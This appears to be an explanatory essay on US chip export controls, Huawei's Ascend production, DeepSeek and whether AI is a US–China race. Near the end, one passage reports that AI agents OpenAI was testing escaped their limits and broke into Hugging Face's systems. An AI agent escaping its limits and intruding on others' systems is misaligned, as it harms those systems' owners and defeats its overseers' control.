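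The Chinese state has supplied both money and customers. The German research institute MERICS finds in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that Beijing reserves its heaviest support for semiconductors and leaves much of the software to large technology companies. China's third national chip fund, launched in May 2024, has $47.5 billion. According to the newsletter AI Central, Shanghai and other cities have begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers.

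Huawei's output has nevertheless depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from the two large South Korean suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's supply of these parts to stockpiling and smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Chinese factories alone could therefore have made fewer than the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips produced in 2025.

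High-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor, is now the tightest limit. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and divides them by the memory they use:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
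| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

On these figures, about a third of the chips need foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Huawei designed the 950PR to work around the shortage. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little reading from memory. It then produces the answer piece by piece, rereading its parameters from memory each time. The 950PR is designed for the first stage, where slow memory matters less, and Huawei reserves the scarce fast memory for the 950DT.

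Huawei also compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 GPUs. Epoch considers linking chips the area where Huawei competes best. But Huawei still needs enough chips to fill these larger systems, and its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so users probably get a smaller share of the chips' theoretical performance.

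### China's countermeasures

On slide 129 of the 2023 edition, Air Street Capital listed three Chinese measures and described the response as "scrambled" in the heading. In May 2023 China barred infrastructure operators from using chips made by Micron, an American memory company with a relatively small position in the Chinese market. It then required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some semiconductors and in solar panels. In August it blocked Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract chipmaker, by withholding regulatory approval. According to the slide, China also suggested that progress on climate pledges might depend on access to semiconductors, but Washington immediately rejected the idea.

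None of these measures made the United States relax its controls. Air Street Capital added that China could restrict metals only so far before it hurt its own exporters. That view was sensible in 2023 but looked too confident two years later. The rare-earth controls of October 2025, which DGA Group credits with the partial American rollback, came too late for that year's report to assess. Rare earths gave China more leverage than the 2023 measures because manufacturers in many industries depend on Chinese supply and cannot replace it quickly.

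Beijing also began to discourage purchases of the chips Washington allowed. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Benaich's summary of the 2025 edition's politics section mentioned both American export "gyrations" and China's push for self-reliance.

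Nvidia's H200 is much more powerful than any chip Huawei makes. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing seems to have accepted a shortage now to guarantee its own chipmakers a market later. Chinese laboratories, which have to train models in the meantime, may well have preferred the H200s.

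### How much computing power China has

If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, then China had about two million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also tracks chips through customs records and production data, and estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts chips by owner rather than location and leaves some out, so the two figures do not show that China's share doubled in 2026.

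Huawei is a long way from closing this gap. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times as many as the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, Chinese practitioners describe Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind. Nvidia also makes about four times as many chips as Huawei. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's total.

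Other estimates are lower still. In *AI American Dream*, testimony in favour of strict controls, Feith cites 6.89 million B300-equivalents for Nvidia and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or 0.9% to 2.3% of Nvidia's total. The disagreement is mostly about how many chips Huawei can finish with the memory available. It matters little for the comparison with Nvidia, but more for judging how soon China could do without imports.

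Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of what the company can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that the site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, at a cost of $6.4 billion. The August 2026 figure is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building designed for 100,000 of the newer Ascend 950s is due to open.

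## Did the controls hold China back, and is AI a two-country race?

The evidence on whether the controls worked is mixed. China has far less AI computing power than the United States, but its best models have come close to the American ones. The State of AI Report has emphasised different parts of this evidence in different years.

### The verdict from 2022 to 2026

The State of AI Report 2022 left open whether US restrictions would lead to advances in Chinese research and development, a question recalled on slide 129 of the 2023 edition. China was already strong in research by some measures. According to Air Street Capital, one of the 2022 edition's key findings was that Chinese institutions produced 4.5 times as many AI papers as American ones.

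The 2023 edition reported that billions of dollars in Chinese subsidies had brought mixed results. Slide 8 described China's response as "patchy" and slide 129 as "scrambled". Both words referred to government policy, not to the work of Chinese laboratories.

Air Street Capital's 2024 State of AI Report said that US sanctions "fail to stop" Chinese models rising up community leaderboards (slide 8), while Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with quality and performance (slide 162). The firm's later summary, that sanctions had a limited effect on Chinese laboratories, is much broader than the claim on slide 8.

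A year later, Air Street Press (2025) called China "a credible and popular #2". DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi were within a few points of OpenAI's models on reasoning and coding. Qwen was also the basis for 40% of new adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In 2026 Benaich described the frontier as a race between three American laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

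Some of these verdicts concern chips and others concern models, so they contradict one another less than they seem to. A country that makes poor chips can still train good models for some time if it has foreign chips.

Air Street Press gave its fullest view in its 2024 essay on Chinese AI. It said it was concerned about the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions and believed technology companies should contribute to national security, but warned that the answers to "who's winning?" and "are sanctions backfiring?" were complicated. It concluded that sanctions were probably harming parts of the Chinese industry while the richest companies coped.

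### What the 2024 leaderboards could show

The claim on slide 8 was true, but stopping Chinese models was never a realistic test of the controls. Air Street Press had itself written a few months earlier that nobody had presented the sanctions as a way to cripple Chinese AI overnight. They were meant to add friction or, in a phrase it quoted from the historian Chris Miller, "to throw sand in the gears". A policy like that can succeed while Chinese models keep improving, as long as they improve more slowly than they would have without it.

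Judging the controls therefore means comparing China's progress with what it would have achieved if it could buy chips freely. Nobody can observe that alternative, but Air Street Capital wrote on slide 37 that Chinese laboratories had focused on computational efficiency to make up for their limited access to GPUs. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said a very good infrastructure team might get the work of 2,000 GPUs out of 1,000. If a shortage of chips changed how these laboratories worked, the controls had an effect, although the laboratories may have benefited from the skills they gained.

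The October 2023 thresholds were also less than a year old when the 2024 edition came out, and a Chinese company could still be training on A800s and H800s it had bought legally before then. According to slide 161, the US government had blocked some shipments ahead of its own deadlines, or pressed other governments to do so, to limit stockpiling.

The leaderboard was a rough measure too. On the site then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for the one they prefer. Slide 19 of the same edition noted that OpenAI's small GPT-4o Mini had scored the same as the full GPT-4o, and that some people worried the ranking mostly measured which writing style users liked. When a test has fixed questions, the weakness is instead that they can leak into a model's training data. Air Street Press reported that Qwen's performance fell by 30 points when xAI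 tested it on a Hungarian school mathematics exam that was set after the model's release.

The rise of Chinese models in 2024 didn't prove that the controls had failed, and the 2026 verdict needs the same caution. The controls may explain why three American laboratories lead, but so may more money, more customers or better researchers.

### DeepSeek

The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that a hedge fund finances. It released a general model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, an essay from mid-2026, gives the scores from DeepSeek's paper:

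| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

These scores are effectively tied. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. But o1 was among the best models in the world, and DeepSeek let anyone download R1.

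Much of the excitement was about cost. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure left out salaries, earlier research, and the trial runs DeepSeek used to choose its design and data. A company that bought 2,048 chips instead of renting them would pay about $60 million upfront, at around $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100.

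On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that AI laboratories would need fewer chips. Air Street Press called the reaction overblown. It pointed to the caveats attached to the cost figure, which it credited to the R1 paper although the figure comes from the V3 report. It also argued that cheaper training leads to more training runs and so to higher demand for chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. Nvidia's later growth supports the argument. By October 2026, its market value was approaching $6 trillion, well above its level before the fall.

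Whether DeepSeek showed that the controls had failed is a separate question. DeepSeek designed its models around the H800's main handicap, its slower links to other chips. The models consist of many small networks, called experts, spread over many chips, and each piece of text goes to only a few experts. The earlier DeepSeek-V2 capped the number of chips that could process each piece, which reduced the traffic between chips, and V3 had a similar cap.

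DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that the 2022 thresholds were too loose, which the Commerce Department had already concluded by October 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the later rules, because if DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, it did so more than a year before V3 came out. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

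### Arguments for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the one AI input in which the United States has a large lead it can protect. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, told Congress that this lead will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying adversaries advanced computing power, restricting more of the parts inside chipmaking machines, and pressing allies not to fill the gap with their own sales. Feith says the government has yet to put these policies into practice.

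The case becomes stronger as laboratories find more uses for chips. Laboratories need chips to train models, run them for customers and test new ideas. Benaich cites Anthropic's internal index, in which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems do more of the research, a laboratory with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. Efficient methods help a laboratory with few chips, but its rivals can copy them, especially if it publishes them, as DeepSeek does.

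Supporters of the controls also doubt that China can soon replace what it cannot buy. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, rejects Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

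Air Street Capital's 2023 edition (slide 129) reported Huang's warning that the restrictions could weaken the market for American manufacturers, which would undercut one of the aims of the CHIPS Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues similarly that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so losing China leaves them less to spend on the next generation. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang also told President Trump that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none.

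The argument about lost sales is weak while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere, though it would matter more if demand fell. The argument about dependence is better, because Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which makes it harder for Huawei to win customers. But Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then objected to the H200 even after Washington had approved it, so selling more chips may no longer be enough to keep China dependent. Critics can reply that the controls taught Beijing to distrust American suppliers. Kyle Chan described to Congress a Chinese effort to localise the whole supply chain, which is consistent with that. But China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

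A less commercial objection is that Chinese companies may compete in another way. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on cheap open-weight models, and on getting people to use them, largely to the limits the controls imposed. This approach could win China influence abroad even without the best model. An expert comment published by Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), argues that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is very likely true, but few supporters of the controls would deny it, since the controls are meant to delay China.

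Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. China has done worst in chipmaking, where the restrictions are also oldest. The full version of Miller's article, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers), dates the current phase of the controls to 2018, when Washington began urging the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet machines from SMIC. China has done best in models, which depend on chips but also on talent, data and methods that export rules have not kept from China.

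The controls have probably held back China's computing power a good deal and its models less. Air Street's position is between the two camps. It shares the supporters' concern about the Chinese government but doubts that Washington has pursued its aim seriously. The 2024 essay treats the largest loopholes as deliberate American choices, which is an argument for enforcing the controls better rather than dropping them.

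### How large the gap between models is

The *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts the best American model at 1,503 points on Arena, the successor to the LMSYS leaderboard, and the best Chinese model at 1,464. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model only slightly more often, with an expected vote share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. Expressing the lead as 2.7% of the score means little because the scale has no natural zero.

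Two models can be close in users' votes but further apart on hard tasks, because most people's questions are easy enough for both to answer equally well. The votes are also weak evidence of how many people each country's companies can serve, which depends directly on chips. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The Next Web (2026) contrasts the narrow gap in performance with the wide gap in spending. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. This comparison exaggerates the efficiency of Chinese laboratories, because private investment excludes state money such as the national chip funds, and much of China's AI development is done by large companies that fund it from their own profits.

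China is ahead on some other measures. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the same Stanford survey found that China leads in patents, publications and autonomous robotics. Air Street Press reported that China also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 41 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which don't generate power all the time, but the country's abundant electricity makes it easier to use Huawei's less efficient chips in large numbers.

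### The leaderboard forecast

In the 2025 edition, Benaich predicted that within a year a Chinese lab would overtake "the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index.

According to the State of AI Report's mid-2026 essay, the clean evidence would be a Chinese model taking first place on a major, widely followed leaderboard for frontier models. The win would have to reflect broad ability, not just a narrow subtask, and survive routine updates. Chinese models were then in the top five of LMArena's overall ranking, but none had taken and held first place.

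In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's WebDev leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they build web pages and applications. The State of AI Report marks the forecast as a hit in its scorecard, but notes that this was a lead on one task leaderboard, not overall or sustained supremacy.

That grade is too generous. The original wording partly supports it, since it required only "a major leaderboard" and Arena's boards are widely followed. But web development is a subtask, and the essay had ruled out this kind of win only months earlier. A partial grade would have been fairer, because the forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the breadth. When the 2026 edition came out, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and Google led Arena's overall ranking.

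Even a clear Chinese win would have been weak evidence about the controls, for the same reasons as in 2024. No forecast the State of AI Report has graded since 2019 tests the controls directly. The closest is a 2024 prediction that challengers would fail to meaningfully weaken Nvidia's market position, which the report marked correct in 2025. It held globally but not in China, where domestic suppliers took a large share. None of the nine open forecasts for 2027 mentions chips or China. A prediction about Huawei's output or Nvidia's sales in China would be easy to grade and much more informative.

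### Two countries or many?

The State of AI Report has often used the language of conflict. One of the 2021 edition's key findings was that AI had become "an actual arms race", but this referred to militaries' reported use of autonomous weapons, so the phrase is a poor description of competition over chips or chatbots. The 2023 edition wrote of "chip wars" and said on slide 128 that the United States had successfully enlisted its allies.

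Other countries appear in these accounts mainly as allies to recruit or customers to win. For example, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, alarmed American intelligence officials because it had both a partnership with OpenAI and holdings in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. Under pressure, G42 sold the Chinese holdings and accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft (2024 edition, slide 165).

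The 2026 edition pays more attention to what such countries want for themselves. Many governments now pursue sovereign AI, meaning computing power or models under their own control. Benaich counts about $138 billion in pledges to selected programmes. Some of these programmes are still choosing suppliers, while others have begun to deliver capacity. By comparison, the British government's 2023 review of computing recommended a cluster of 3,000 GPUs (slide 131).

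The new total, pledged over several years, is still small next to private spending. Four American cloud companies expect to invest about $733 billion in 2026 alone, more than five times as much. Most of the hardware also comes from American suppliers. Nvidia reported more than $30 billion in sovereign AI revenue in its 2026 financial year, and an index by the think tank CNAS shows countries returning to Nvidia to build their domestic capacity. This is good for Washington by Miller's measure of infrastructure, but it leaves the buyers dependent on a country that can cut them off, as the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed.

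Benaich advises Europe to build enough capacity to keep essential work running through a cutoff, and to have something to bargain with, such as land with a power supply. As an investor in European AI companies, he would benefit if governments followed this advice, but it is more realistic than full self-sufficiency. In 2025 he forecast that "AI neutrality", or staying out of the contest, would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine, and a year later he graded that forecast a miss.

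The contest to build leading AI models can still fairly be called a two-country race, though that description overstates China's position in chips. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's AI survey, finds that advanced models and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a few countries. SiliconANGLE reports from the same survey that AI is "no longer a two-horse race" and that 44 countries have state-backed supercomputing clusters, but having a cluster does not mean a country has a leading model.

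The two countries' AI industries are also less separate than the word "race" suggests. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked requests containing attack code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities and for international coordination. Chip controls would complicate any such agreement, because a deal that froze both countries' current positions would keep China behind in computing power.
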